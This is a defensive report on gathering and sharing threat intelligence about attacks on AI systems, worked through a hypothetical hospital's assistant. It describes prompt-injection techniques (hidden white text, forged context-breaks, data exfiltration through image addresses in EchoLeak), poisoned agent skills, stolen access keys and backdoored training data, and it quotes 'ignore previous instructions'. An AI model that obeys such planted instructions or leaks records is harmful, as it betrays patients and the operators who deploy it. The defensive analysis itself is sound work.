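# Threat intelligence for AI systems, and how operators share it with cyber agencies, regulators and police

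## What threat intelligence is and who exchanges it

Threat intelligence is evaluated information about who attacks computer systems, how they do it and what traces they leave, produced to support decisions. Its methods come from military intelligence, and governments and companies have long applied them to networks, servers and office software. Organisations that run AI systems now need threat intelligence too, because attackers can target a model, the data behind it or the tools it controls. This report calls these organisations operators (EU law calls them "deployers"), whether they built the model or rent it from a model provider.

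A hypothetical German hospital group runs an assistant that answers patients' messages, reads their records and can send email. The assistant uses a model owned by an outside company. One obvious danger is prompt injection, in which somebody writes instructions into a text the model will read, such as a referral letter, and the model follows them although the hospital never intended it to.

*Guide to Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (Johnson, Badger and colleagues, 2016), published by the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes threat information from threat intelligence. Threat information is anything that might help an organisation protect itself or notice an attacker. It becomes intelligence when an analyst has combined, interpreted or enriched it enough to provide context for a decision. For example, a network address in the hospital group's mail log is raw data. The head of security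 can act on it once an analyst adds that letters with hidden instructions reached two other clinics from that address last week, and says how sure she is.

Some organisations set a rule for how sure they must be before they use a piece of information. CERT-EU, which defends the EU's own institutions, grades each source from A (completely reliable) to F and each piece of information from 1 (confirmed by other sources) to 6. Of the 36 possible combinations, CERT-EU's *Cyber Threat Intelligence framework* admits only A1, A2, B1 and B2 into its products. This filter is strict enough to exclude a report that other sources have confirmed if it came from a source rated only "fairly reliable". It would also exclude the first report of a new attack on AI assistants if it came from an unknown researcher. An operator with fewer sources may well want a lower threshold, but it needs some threshold to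 produce intelligence rather than just collect data.

A list of vulnerabilities is also not intelligence, since a weakness may exist for years without anyone exploiting it. In *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues (2026) counted 40 vulnerabilities and ten reports in the AI Vulnerability Database, an open collection to which anyone can contribute. One report describes a model that scores sentences as positive or negative, and that gave biased scores to a neutral sentence about where a film was shot, depending on the country. This is a defect, but no attacker was involved. Incident reports cover events that did happen, but each records only a single event, and many involve no attack either. The AI Incident Database held 1,366 distinct incidents in March 2026, including one in which a self-driving car killed a pedestrian. Krawczyk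 and colleagues see intelligence as connecting known weaknesses to real incidents, attackers' methods and the circumstances of the organisation under threat.

### Levels of intelligence, and the cycle that produces it

A board member and the person who runs the mail filter need different information about the same threat. The UK government's *Cyber Threat Intelligence in Government* (2019), a guide for departments that want to set up a team, therefore distinguishes three levels of threat intelligence.

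Strategic intelligence consists of written reports for senior managers. In the hospital group, it might be a short paper on whether the criminals who extort hospitals have begun to attack through AI assistants. The board would read it before letting the assistant send email unsupervised. Operational intelligence describes particular attackers and their methods, such as a gang that hides instructions in white text in referral letters to make an assistant forward records to an outside mailbox. Tactical intelligence is the technical detail that staff load into their defences, such as the gang's sender domains and a phrase that recurs in its letters.

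Definitions of these labels vary, so two suppliers can offer "tactical intelligence" and mean different things. Recorded Future's *How Strategic Threat Intelligence Informs Better Security Decisions* uses "tactical" for attackers' techniques, which the UK government classes as operational, and keeps "operational" for specific incoming attacks.

At every level the work follows the same cycle, which the British guide divides into direction, collection, processing, analysis and dissemination. Direction means choosing the question, which for the hospital group could be whether a person should approve each email the assistant wants to send. Staff then collect relevant material, such as mail logs, records of what the assistant read and did, notices from the model provider and accounts from other hospitals. They process it for analysis by removing duplicates, converting everything to one format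 and taking out patients' names. Analysts might find that two attempts against other hospitals would have worked on this assistant too, because it opens attachments from strangers. Dissemination means giving that finding to whoever can order the approval step. That person's decision raises the next question, which is whether the attempts have stopped.

The guide treats direction as the most important phase because it drives all the others. It also says that a department thinking of spending money on intelligence should consider whether it can use what it receives. A warning has little value if it reaches a system owner who has no power to change the system.

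### Indicators and techniques

An indicator is an observable trace of an attack that a defender can search for, such as a network address or a pattern of text. A technique is a described method of attack that stays recognisable when the indicators change. Attackers can replace indicators far more easily than they can change techniques. Paine, Whitehouse and colleagues (2023) explain why in *Indicators of Compromise (IoCs) and Their Role in Attack Defence*, using the Pyramid of Pain, which ranks traces by how hard they are for an attacker to change.

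File hashes are at the bottom. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file's exact content, so a trivial edit to the file produces a new hash that doesn't match the defender's entry. Network addresses and domain names are somewhat harder for the attacker to change, perhaps requiring a new hosting provider and a change to the code. Artefacts of the attack, such as the timing of malicious software's contact with its controller, come next, followed by the attacker's tools. Techniques are at the top, because an attacker who has to give one up may need a whole new plan.

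Techniques stay useful for longer than hashes, but they take intensive work to diagnose and give a less precise match. A hash is easy to gather and identifies one file precisely. Paine and colleagues report a similar pattern in AlienVault, an open exchange for threat data, which in January 2023 held about 5.5 million hashes of one common type, some 27,000 families of malicious software and 631 groups, by which they mean combinations of techniques. Domain names were an exception, at almost 65 million, and they suspect this is partly because some software generates names automatically. Paine and colleagues count techniques as a kind of indicator, while Johnson and colleagues list the two separately. Separate terms are more practical because techniques and indicators go out of date at such different speeds.

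Both kinds of trace occur in attacks on AI systems. The security company ReversingLabs found malicious model files on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, and Krawczyk and colleagues reprint the files' hashes and a network address connected to them. Hashes work against these files as they do against any other malicious software, and fail in the same way. Prompt injection is harder to defend against because there may be no malicious file, only a sentence that the attacker can easily reword or translate. The attacker still uses the same technique, which is to plant instructions in a document that an assistant will read on somebody else's behalf. MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of techniques used against AI systems, describes attacks at that level. Blocking one phrase would delay the gang only briefly, but if the hospital group stops the assistant from writing to outside addresses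 after reading a stranger's letter, the gang needs another way to get the records out.

### Formats and labels for passing it on

When one organisation emails threat intelligence to another, the recipient has to read it and type it out again. STIX (Structured Threat Information Expression) is a standard machine-readable format that removes this step. *Introduction to Structured Threat Information Expression (STIX)*, published by OASIS, the standards body that maintains the format, explains it as a graph. Some points are concepts, such as a campaign, an attacker or an indicator, and others are observed facts, such as a file or an address. Links show how the points are related. For example, they can show that a campaign is attributed to an attacker, who uses malicious software that communicates with a server at a particular domain. The recipient therefore gets the domain together with the reason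 for distrusting it, and can load both into its tools within seconds.

OASIS designed the TAXII (Trusted Automated Exchange of Intelligence Information) protocol to transport STIX between organisations, although STIX can also be sent by other means. OASIS (2021) approved version 2.1 of both as full standards, so governments can cite them in procurement.

Neither standard specifies how far a recipient may pass the material on. Most sharers mark those limits with the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of colour labels maintained by FIRST, an international forum of incident response teams. The source chooses the label. FIRST's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)* defines four labels, one of which has a stricter variant.

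| Label | To whom the recipient may pass the information |
|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Nobody: it stays with the individuals who received it |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's own organisation who need to know |
| TLP:AMBER | People who need to know in the recipient's organisation and among its clients |
| TLP:GREEN | Peers and partner organisations in the recipient's community, but not through public channels |
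| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone |

In this scheme, "clients" means only those who receive cybersecurity services from the organisation, which affects anyone who rents a model. Suppose the hospital group receives a TLP:AMBER warning about attacks on its assistant. Its model provider is best placed to fix the model, but is ordinarily neither part of the group nor its client, so the group has to ask the source for permission before forwarding the warning. A source who wants the provider to know should say so at the outset, or choose TLP:GREEN if the provider belongs to the same community.

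Compliance with the labels depends on trust. They have no legal force, according to the *TLP 2.0 Fact Sheet* from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), and FIRST adds that they do not affect freedom-of-information laws. Older documents can confuse readers because TLP:CLEAR was called TLP:WHITE before August 2022, and the British guide of 2019 carries the old label. Paine and colleagues mix up the two AMBER labels.

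### The parts of an AI system that attackers can reach

Conventional threat intelligence covers attacks on networks, servers and software. AI systems have all of these, and Krawczyk and colleagues add training data, model weights (the numbers learned in training) and the interfaces through which other programs call the model. Who controls each part depends on the contract, but when an operator rents a model over the internet, control is usually divided as follows.

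| Part | What an attacker may do | Who controls it when the model is rented |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Plant examples that teach the model wrong or hidden behaviour | The provider, except for data that the operator supplies for extra training |
| Model files | Steal them, or substitute a file with a hidden function | The provider |
| Software packages | Tamper with a code library that the system loads | Each side for its own software; the operator for the application around the model |
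| Access keys | Steal a key and use the model or the data behind it | The operator for the keys it holds; the provider can cancel those it issued |
| Inputs | Insert instructions by prompt injection | The operator decides what the model may read, but outsiders write much of it |
| Connected tools | Misuse the assistant's powers, such as sending email | The operator, which grants the permissions |

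The hospital group therefore cannot check the model for a hidden function and relies on its provider to report one. It has much more control over what a successful attacker can do, because it decides which records the assistant can open and where the assistant can send them.

### Which events count as attacks

CISA's (2025) playbook for sharing information about AI incidents and vulnerabilities defines an AI cybersecurity incident as any event that "actually or imminently jeopardizes, without lawful authority," an AI system's confidentiality, integrity or availability. This means that someone without the right to do so exposes the system's secrets, alters it or puts it out of action, or is about to. The definition also covers other systems that the AI system enables or creates, and information stored on any of them. *AI Incident Management*, a presentation for NIST (Raunak and Cihon, 2026),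 adopts this as its working definition and gives examples including prompt injection, model theft and poisoned training data.

The definition can cover an attack that failed, but the word "imminently" leaves unclear whether it covers an injection that a filter caught easily. It excludes tests that the operator has authorised and much of the harm that AI systems cause when no intruder is involved.

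Raunak and Cihon put that remainder in a second category, "AI-induced incidents", in which the AI system is the source of the harm and not its target. The category includes misuse, as when a state's hackers run operations against other targets through several accounts with an AI company, and malfunction, as when a model invents facts or encourages a user's delusions. It makes sense for operators to distinguish between attack, misuse and malfunction, because each may concern a different authority. A national cyber agency will want to hear of an attack on the assistant. Use of the assistant to defraud people elsewhere is primarily a matter for the police and for the provider, which can close accounts. A malfunction that harms a patient may belong with the regulator for medical products. A data protection authority may have an interest in a leak of personal data, whatever the cause.

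These categories are not always easy to separate. Raunak and Cihon list model theft as an attack, but they classify training an uncensored copy of a model on the original's answers as misuse, which a provider might reasonably call theft. The hospital group has a harder problem, because it may not know at first which kind of incident it has. If its assistant has sent a patient's record to a stranger, it may have followed an instruction in a letter, followed an instruction from an employee, or confused two addresses. The email looks the same in all three cases, and the group can tell them apart only with a record of what the model had read beforehand.

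### Who does what

Intelligence vendors collect and analyse threat data and sell the results as feeds of indicators or written reports. Model providers supply and maintain the model, and can see patterns of abuse across many customers that no single operator could notice. Information sharing and analysis centres (ISACs) are membership bodies, often for one industry, through which companies exchange intelligence. National cyber agencies, such as CISA or the National Cyber Security Centre in the UK, help organisations defend their systems and issue warnings, often free of charge. Regulators check whether organisations meet their legal duties, receive legally required reports and can impose penalties. Police investigate crimes and, with prosecutors and courts, can arrest suspects and seize the servers from which an attack came, which none of the others can do.

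## Working out which threats to an AI system matter

Vendors, agencies and researchers publish more about attacks on AI systems than any operator can read, and most of it wouldn't affect what a given operator does. To choose what to follow, an operator lists what it has to protect and which suppliers it depends on, identifies the decisions that outside information could change, and turns each decision into a question. It then ranks the questions by how likely the attack is and how much damage it would do, and revises the list on fixed dates. This procedure isn't specific to AI, but the evidence for ranking attacks on AI systems is new and patchy.

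### From assets to questions

The example hospital group runs six hospitals and has a security team of four, none of whom works full-time on threat intelligence. Its own developers built the patient-messaging assistant, which reaches the rented model over the internet with an access key. Patients can attach files to their messages, including referral letters from outside doctors, and the assistant can send email to any address.

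The assistant's logs belong on the list of assets along with the records, the key and the power to send email, but they are easier to forget. *Your Space is My Zone* (2026), a study of AI applications on model-sharing sites, found 9,372 applications that logged what their users typed. It also found 62 applications that logged personal medical data, such as patient histories, and 138 that captured credentials. The hospital group's logs may therefore hold much of what an attacker would want from the records system.

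For suppliers, the hospital group can borrow a layout from OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that runs on a user's own computer and acts through connected apps. OpenClaw's *Threat model (MITRE ATLAS)* begins with a table that lists components, such as the gateway that handles logins, the connections to chat services and the marketplace for add-ons, and marks which ones the analysis covers. The group's version would include the model provider, the cloud host, the maintainers of the open-source packages in the assistant, and the public registries from which its developers install add-ons for their coding tools. A useful extra column would name who would tell the group if each part were compromised, though for some parts nobody would.

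It is safer to base each intelligence question on a decision the organisation has to make. If the hospital board must decide whether the assistant may email outsiders without approval, the question is whether attackers are already misusing assistants that can. A simple test is to write down two possible answers and what the group would do in each case. If it would do the same thing, the question can go. Recorded Future's *How to Develop Effective Intelligence Requirements* suggests starting from an organisation's goals, its assets, the attackers it is watching for and its executives' worries. Those prompts are good for an interview with the board, but they tend to produce topics. One of the sample questions in Dataminr's *Create Intelligence Requirements in 5 Easy Steps* is which ransomware is targeting American financial institutions, and an analyst could answer that every month for years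 without anybody acting differently.

CISA's *Intelligence Requirements* adds that the more critical the decision a question informs, the higher the question's priority should be. It also keeps the list of questions short by leaving published flaws in a desktop office suite to routine patching.

Three grades of likelihood are enough for the ranking, since percentages would suggest more precision than the evidence supports. The hospital group could call an attack likely if criminals have repeatedly carried it out against ordinary companies, moderately likely if there are a few real cases or many attempts of unknown success, and unlikely if only researchers have demonstrated it. How serious the damage is depends on the operator. A hospital would rank harm to patients and exposure of their records above a large bill.

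### Attacks observed in 2025 and 2026

The strongest evidence concerns stolen access keys, which let a thief use a model at the owner's expense. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) draws on break-ins investigated by Mandiant, Google's incident response business. In one case, the thieves made more than 500,000 calls to models in under eight hours, according to Sugue's *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (2026). In another, a resale service ran up almost $1 million in costs on a victim's account while charging its customers about $60 a month. Some thieves found valid credentials in public code on GitHub. Several victims were billed for a model service that the attackers had switched on after entering their cloud accounts.

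The victims were in the Americas and Asia-Pacific and worked in finance, retail, technology and transport. None was a European hospital, but that may be due more to which victims called Mandiant than to which targets the thieves prefer.

Counts of leaked keys are far larger but less informative. GitGuardian, a company that scans public code for credentials, reports in *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) that it found 1,275,105 leaked secrets for AI services in 2025, up 81% in a year. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026), discussing an earlier GitGuardian count, explains that such figures depend on what the detector recognises and how it treats duplicates, and that finding a key does not show that it still worked or that anyone abused it. *Keys on Doormats* (2026) applied a stricter test to 10 million popular websites and found 1,748 valid keys for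 14 online services. Healthcare providers were among the organisations exposed. About half of the keys disappeared within two weeks of the researchers' warnings.

Attackers also publish malicious models. On 7 May 2026 the security company HiddenLayer found a repository on Hugging Face that imitated OpenAI's Privacy Filter and copied its description almost word for word. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) explains that the repository included a script that installed data-stealing software on Windows computers. The site's counter showed more than 200,000 downloads before Hugging Face removed the repository. Glitchwire's *A Fake OpenAI Model Hit #1 on Hugging Face* reports that HiddenLayer suspects somebody inflated that number, so it can't be read as a count of victims.

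*DITTO* (2026) gives an idea of how common dangerous files are among new and popular models. It looked for model files saved in Pickle, a format that can run code when somebody opens the file. Hugging Face had scan results for 8,859 of these files and labelled 21 "unsafe" and 2,998 "caution". An unsafe label doesn't prove that anyone meant harm. The count would also leave out HiddenLayer's find, where the harmful code was in an ordinary script next to the model.

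The public evidence on compromised software packages is thinner. In *Testimony of Sandra Joyce*, Joyce (2026), a vice-president at Google Threat Intelligence, told a US House subcommittee that a criminal group known as TeamPCP had claimed responsibility for compromising several popular GitHub code repositories and some of the automated jobs that build and publish software there. She said that one widely used package could have exposed the AI keys of many organisations. She gave no number of victims, and the group's own claim is a weak basis for attribution. The route is still worth an operator's attention because, according to Joyce, attackers were targeting the software that connects models to other systems, while the leading models themselves were highly resilient to direct compromise.

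Researchers have measured malicious agent add-ons more carefully. An agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out tasks. One common kind of add-on, a "skill", packages written instructions with optional scripts. For *Do Not Mention This to the User*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 98,380 skills from two public registries in January 2026. They narrowed these to 4,287 by searching for suspicious patterns, then ran those in isolated containers baited with fake credentials. Of the skills they ran, 762 behaved suspiciously, for example by sending out the credentials or contacting a server that their descriptions did not mention. Two researchers reviewed each of the 762 and confirmed 157 as malicious, or 0.16% of the original collection. One actor was behind 54% of the malicious skills. One of the 157, an email skill, secretly copied every message to an attacker.

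The 157 confirmed skills are a lower bound, because each test run lasted at most 60 seconds and would have missed a skill that waited longer. Liu and colleagues checked a sample of 413 of the 4,130 suspicious skills they had not confirmed, and judged 1.9% of the sample to be missed attacks. If that rate held for all 4,130, there would be about 80 more attacks. Another 93.2% of the sample contained triggers that had not fired in time, and it is unclear what those skills would eventually do.

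Other counts differ because they measure different things. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) confirmed 76 malicious skills from ClawHub, OpenClaw's marketplace, but it counted renamed copies separately, and there was no time to review everything the scanner flagged. *MalSkillBench* (2026) gathered 703 from the same marketplace. Of these, 607 told the user or the agent to install a fake prerequisite, because a few large campaigns had produced most of the collection. That pattern is more useful to an operator than any of the totals, because a ban on installing prerequisites from unknown sources would have stopped most of the 703.

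Prompt injection has the least reliable count. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) scanned posts and comments on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and found 5,105 matches for attempts to manipulate agents, including phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". This kind of search also picks up jokes and discussions of the subject, and it misses attacks that are worded differently. The scan is decent evidence that attempts happen in the open, but it doesn't measure how often they work, because it can't show whether an agent obeyed.

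An attacker can also copy a model by sending it a great many questions and training another model on the answers, which is called distillation. Chris Meserole, who directs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of six large AI companies, spoke at the same hearing as Joyce. He said that the rise of "adversarial distillation" made the hacking abilities of advanced models more dangerous to critical infrastructure. He is an interested party, and his statement is much weaker evidence than a measurement. The Forum's members exchange threat intelligence through a private channel, so they probably know more than they have published. An operator that rents its model has little to decide about distillation, since the model belongs to someone else.

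### What the published counts leave out

Investigators learn only about attacks whose victims contact them. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that scans of public registries miss the add-ons that companies share privately. Successful prompt injection may be the most under-reported attack, because a victim without good logs can mistake it for an ordinary malfunction and not report it.

Specialists also seem to suspect that too little threat intelligence is shared. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society to rank what the field should do. Trusted systems for sharing threat intelligence and incident reports came second in importance, behind a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI. Several of the researchers disclose that they work for companies that sell AI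 security services, but the recommendation would be odd if existing channels already worked well.

The absence of German hospitals from the published cases is therefore weak evidence that they are safe. The figures are good enough to distinguish between attacks that make money for criminals today and attacks that exist only in demonstrations, but they can't support a claim such as "a hospital has a 3% annual risk of losing a key".

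### OpenClaw and the steps that attacks share

Besides counting reported incidents, analysts can break them into steps to see which steps recur. A defence at a shared step may stop many attacks. MITRE (2026), which maintains the ATLAS catalogue, analysed four OpenClaw cases this way, dated between 25 January and 3 February 2026.

In the earliest case, a researcher found hundreds of OpenClaw control panels open to the internet. The researcher could read credentials for connected services from the agent's configuration file, then give the agent orders through its chat window. The next day's case was a poisoned skill whose hidden prompt made the agent run commands on the user's computer. The 1 February case was an attack that needed only one click on a malicious link. It changed the agent's configuration, after which an attacker could turn off user confirmation and run commands outside the agent's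 protected environment. In the last case, HiddenLayer's researchers put instructions in a web page. An agent that read the page ran a script that added lasting instructions to its future prompts and let the attacker send it new commands from a remote server.

MITRE matched each step to an ATLAS technique and drew the results as a graph of possible routes. The recurring techniques were prompt injection, getting the agent to use its tools, and changing the agent's configuration. An attacker can enter through a web page, an add-on or an open control panel, but in all four cases the attacker does the damage by misusing the agent's powers. Filtering web pages would have addressed only some of these routes. MITRE recommends, among other measures, limiting what the agent may do after reading untrusted material, which applies to more of them.

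In MITRE's announcement, *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* (2026), Sundar calls these "chokepoint techniques that adversaries rely on". The four cases don't show that adversaries rely on them, because researchers carried out all four. PromptRiskDB, a site that republishes ATLAS data, labels the case of the open control panels an exercise. According to its page on the poisoned skill, *Supply Chain Compromise via Poisoned ClawdBot Skill*, the researcher's code only contacted the researcher's own server and warned the user.

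MITRE separates techniques that have been "demonstrated" from those "realized" in the wild, and most of its OpenClaw entries are in the demonstrated group. It proposes this measure of maturity as a proxy for real-world likelihood, but the proxy is rough because researchers tend to choose new or striking attacks, while criminals may be content with a stolen key. The graph shows how attacks on an agent fit together more reliably than it predicts which ones will occur. The evidence is better for poisoned skills, because the 157 skills confirmed by Liu and colleagues were real attacks that used the same route.

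Given the one-click case, if the hospital group decides that a person must approve outgoing email, it should enforce this in the mail system rather than in the assistant's own settings, where a successful attacker might switch it off.

### Five questions for the hospital group

With this evidence the group can fill in its list. The grades are judgements, and another hospital could reasonably choose differently.

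| Rank | Question | Likelihood | Damage | Decision it serves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Are attackers using letters or emails to make AI assistants disclose records, and what has stopped them? | Medium | High | Whether a person must approve each email to an outside address |
| 2 | How do thieves obtain model-access keys, and have they begun to target hospitals? | High | Medium | How low to set the spending cap, and how often to replace the key |
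| 3 | Has anyone tampered with a software package that the assistant loads? | Medium | High | Whether to hold back updates, replace keys or take the assistant offline |
| 4 | Which malicious add-ons imitate tools that the group's developers use? | Medium | Medium | Whether developers may install add-ons from public registries |
| 5 | Has anyone broken into the model provider or altered its model? | Low | High | Whether to pay for a second provider as a reserve |

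The top three have similar grades, so their order depends on how important each decision is. Approval of outgoing email comes first because it determines how much harm any successful injection can do, and because staff would have to read every message. The board will want to know whether the threat justifies that work.

Ranked by likelihood alone, key theft would come first. A low spending cap limits the bill from a stolen key, but a thief who reaches the cap also stops the assistant from answering patients. Reports of how quickly thieves spend would help the group set the cap and decide who gets an alert at night.

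Tampered packages rank third because public evidence is limited and the group has a decision to make only when a warning names a package it uses. It needs an up-to-date list of its packages to recognise such a warning. Add-ons threaten the developers' computers more than the assistant, but those computers may hold the assistant's key.

A break-in at the provider is the least likely of the five threats, but there is a precedent at another kind of AI supplier. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* recounts that on 1 June 2024 Hugging Face disclosed unauthorised access to secrets that customers had stored for their hosted applications. Hugging Face advised those affected to replace their credentials. The group could replace its own within an hour of learning about a break-in, so it mostly needs its provider to promise prompt notice. The list omits malicious model files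 and the copying of a model through its outputs because neither would change any decision the group can make while it rents a model.

A review every three months would suit a team of this size, with an extra one whenever the assistant gains a new tool, the group changes supplier or an attack succeeds. Annual reviews are too slow. Anthropic introduced skills in its coding agent Claude Code in October 2025, and by January 2026 Liu and colleagues could collect 98,380 of them. A list written in September 2025 and reviewed annually would have had no question about skills until September 2026. At each review the team should also remove any question whose answers have not affected a decision.

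### If the group hosts the model itself

The group might instead download an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the trained weights, and run it on its own servers. Prompt injection would stay at the top of the list, since the model would read the same letters and the assistant would have the same powers, but the rest would change considerably.

The second priority would be a new question about how attackers find and exploit self-hosted model servers. The answer would help the operator decide who can reach its server and how they must log in. For *OllamaDrama*, Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis (2026) set up four decoys that imitated Ollama, a popular program for running models that requires no login by default. Between 29 June and 20 September 2026, the decoys recorded 290,887 interactions from 2,793 network addresses. Most were automated searches, and one address alone sent 63,690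 requests, so the total exaggerates the number of attackers. Some visitors tried to install cryptocurrency miners, interfere with the stored models or exhaust the server's capacity. The decoys had no real model behind them, so they could record attempts but not what a successful intruder would have done next.

Attackers may also sell access to an exposed server. SecurityWeek reported that the security company Pillar observed more than 35,000 attack sessions in one campaign. The attackers scanned the internet for open AI systems, tested what they found within two to eight hours and sold access through a marketplace offering more than 30 models. If a developer opens the hospital's server to the internet for one afternoon of testing, attackers could find and probe it before the developer closes it.

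The question about tampered packages would remain third, but it would now cover the software that runs the model, which the provider used to maintain. The fourth question would be about fake or malicious models, asking whose releases attackers are imitating and in what file formats. The answer would help the group decide which publishers to trust and whether to refuse formats that can run code. The question about add-ons would move down to fifth.

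The group would no longer need to ask about the provider, but it would lose the provider's ability to notice abuse across many customers. Copying the model through its outputs would still hardly matter unless the group had trained its version further on patients' data, because anyone can download the original. Key theft would drop out of the top five threats, but the group should keep one alarm for it. Some victims in Mandiant's cases had never activated the model services that thieves ran up bills on, so a hospital with any cloud account needs to know when somebody switches such a service on.

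## Recording attacks on AI systems so that others can detect them

An operator that has discovered an attack can help others only if it describes something they can look for in their own systems. For ordinary intrusions, this description is usually a list of indicators, such as file hashes and network addresses, which still help when an attacker hides a program in a model file. AI systems also need new indicators, and Krawczyk and colleagues propose three: suspicious model weights, unusual patterns in a dataset and altered training scripts.

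Because a training script is a text file, a company can compare it with the version it approved and see every changed line. Tampering with a dataset is harder to detect. An attacker who wants to teach a model a hidden response might plant a rare phrase in hundreds of examples, always with the same answer, but a harmless template can leave the same pattern. Tampering with weights is harder still to detect, because nobody can read billions of numbers and tell which of them look wrong. Krawczyk and colleagues leave the design and testing of indicators for such tampering to future work.

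The ordinary indicators go stale. Krawczyk and colleagues reprint four network addresses that the security company NSFOCUS investigated in connection with nine malicious models from one Hugging Face account. Two have no recorded attack dates. A third was last used for a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, in December 2019, and the fourth was active for two days in October 2022. One of the undated addresses belongs to a Sri Lankan education and research network. An operator that blocked all four today would probably stop no attacks and might block students who use that network.

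### Hashes of model files

An exact hash of a model file is as easy to defeat as any other file hash. An attacker need only change one weight in the last decimal place to give the file a new hash, and the model will still give the same answers. Harmless changes, such as training the model a little further or converting it to a smaller format, also produce a new hash. Each hash matches only one file, so a defender needs four to recognise the two malicious repositories that Krawczyk and colleagues list, which held two files each.

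Exact hashes are more dependable for confirming that a file is good. An operator that downloads an open-weight model can compare its copy's hash with the one the developer published, and any difference is a reason not to use the copy.

A defender needs a measure of similarity to recognise an altered copy of a bad file. Fuzzy hashing, a technique from malware analysis, gives similar files similar fingerprints. One method, TLSH, counts short byte patterns in a file and condenses the counts into a short digest. Another, LZJD, breaks each file into a set of byte sequences and estimates the share that two files have in common. A small edit changes few of these patterns or sequences, so the similarity score changes little.

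Deep hashing compares features of the content instead of raw bytes. Software extracts features from the model, such as its architecture, the statistics of its weights or the way it splits text into tokens. A neural network trained to give similar inputs similar strings then turns these features into a short string of ones and zeros. The Hamming distance between two strings is the number of positions at which they differ. The strings 10110010 and 10110110 differ in one position out of eight. Comparing short strings is fast, so a defender can check a new file against a large collection and examine only the near matches.

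The evidence that Krawczyk and colleagues cite for these methods comes mainly from malicious software. It doesn't establish how well the methods would find malicious AI models, and there are reasons to expect problems. Thousands of harmless models descend from the same few open-weight ones and will resemble each other closely. A fake that copies a genuine model's weights and adds a harmful script will look like the genuine model because the weights are identical. An attacker may also be able to insert a hidden function while changing the weights very little. A similarity score is therefore better evidence of where a model came from than of whether it is dangerous. A useful test would alter known malicious models in many small ways, then count both the altered copies that a method catches and the harmless related models that it flags. Until somebody publishes such a test, a near match justifies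 little more than opening the file in an isolated environment.

### Describing a prompt injection without relying on its wording

Attackers can reword a prompt at will, so the text of one attack is a poor indicator of the next. Yet McHugh (2026) observes in *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* that specialists quote a prompt injection rather than describing its working parts, as they would for an ordinary software exploit. An attacker who wants to see a customer's record can ask the model to show the current customer's information, pull up the active account or dump the customer's row from the database. The model may do the same thing each time, but a search for the wording of one request will find only attacks that copied it.

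That is still useful while a campaign lasts, because a gang may send the same letter to thirty hospitals in one weekend. For longer-term use, McHugh proposes recording three things separately: what the attacker wanted (the intent), the wording, and what the system did.

McHugh's model has seven components. The carrier is the innocent-looking content that holds the instruction, and concealment is whatever hides the instruction from people or filters. In a CV with white text on a white page, the CV is the carrier and the white text is the concealment. The context-break makes the model treat its earlier task as finished, for example with a forged marker for the end of a document. Privilege escalation is how the attacker gets the model to do something it otherwise wouldn't. The payload is the instruction itself, with the attacker's intents in order and the effect on the system.

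The other two components are the delivery vector and the return channel. The delivery vector is direct if the attacker types the instruction into the system, and indirect if the attacker plants it in content that the system reads. The return channel is the route by which results reach the attacker. McHugh records persistence in a separate field, because an instruction that arrives in an email can survive in the assistant's memory after somebody deletes the email, and whoever cleans up needs to know if it has.

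In June 2025, the company Aim Security described EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot that shows how the parts of an attack combine. The carrier was a long email that repeated the instructions under many topic headings, so that Copilot would be likely to retrieve it whatever the user asked about. Copilot then took secrets from material it could already read and put them into the address of an image. The return channel was a Microsoft Teams service that Copilot's security rules trusted. The image address pointed to this service, so Microsoft's own servers passed the data on to the attacker.

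McHugh classes EchoLeak as "capability abuse" because Copilot used access it legitimately had. The alternative is "alignment bypass", in which the attacker gets the model to do something it would otherwise refuse to do. Operators should keep this distinction because it indicates who can fix the problem. Only the provider can retrain a model whose refusals are too easy to bypass, but the operator can remove permissions the assistant doesn't need.

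Some attacks have no return channel. In June 2025 Check Point Research found a malicious program containing text that instructed any AI model analysing it to report that it was harmless. The trick failed on every model Check Point tried. McHugh still records it, which is reasonable because a better-written version would have the same structure.

Two organisations may fill in these fields differently. McHugh supplies labelling rules but no test in which several analysts label the same attacks independently, and expects analysts to disagree about where one intent ends and the next begins. The nearest evidence is a study by other researchers, in which a different set of labels raised GPT-5's detection of jailbreaks from 65.9% to 78.0%. As McHugh acknowledges, that supports structured labels in general, not these seven. McHugh also wants analysts to group attacks into campaigns by matching fields.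 This seems optimistic for common combinations, because two unconnected gangs could both hide instructions in letters and have records emailed to them. Matching fields are a good reason to use the same defence against two attacks, but weak evidence that the same group carried out both.

### MITRE ATLAS as a shared vocabulary

A record of an attack is easier to find if it uses the same names for techniques as other people do. MITRE ATLAS gives each technique a stable identifier, such as AML.T0051 for prompt injection. It follows the layout of ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer systems, and groups techniques under tactics, which are the attacker's aims at each stage, such as getting in or stealing data. Only ATLAS has the other two tactics described here. One is gaining access to a model, which can mean anything from sending it questions to holding its weights,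 and the other is preparing an attack on the model, for example by building a copy to practise on.

MITRE ATLAS release 2026.05, dated 27 May 2026, has 16 tactics and 101 techniques, according to MITRE's data file. CyberDefenders' *What Is MITRE ATLAS?* counts about 170 techniques, including sub-techniques, and 57 case studies. The training company EC-Council lists 35 mitigations. The catalogue has grown quickly since September 2025, when it had 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques, 26 mitigations and 33 case studies (MITRE, *Updates*, 2025). MITRE now issues releases monthly, according to Cunningham and Dotter's *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (2026), so a record should state which release its author used.

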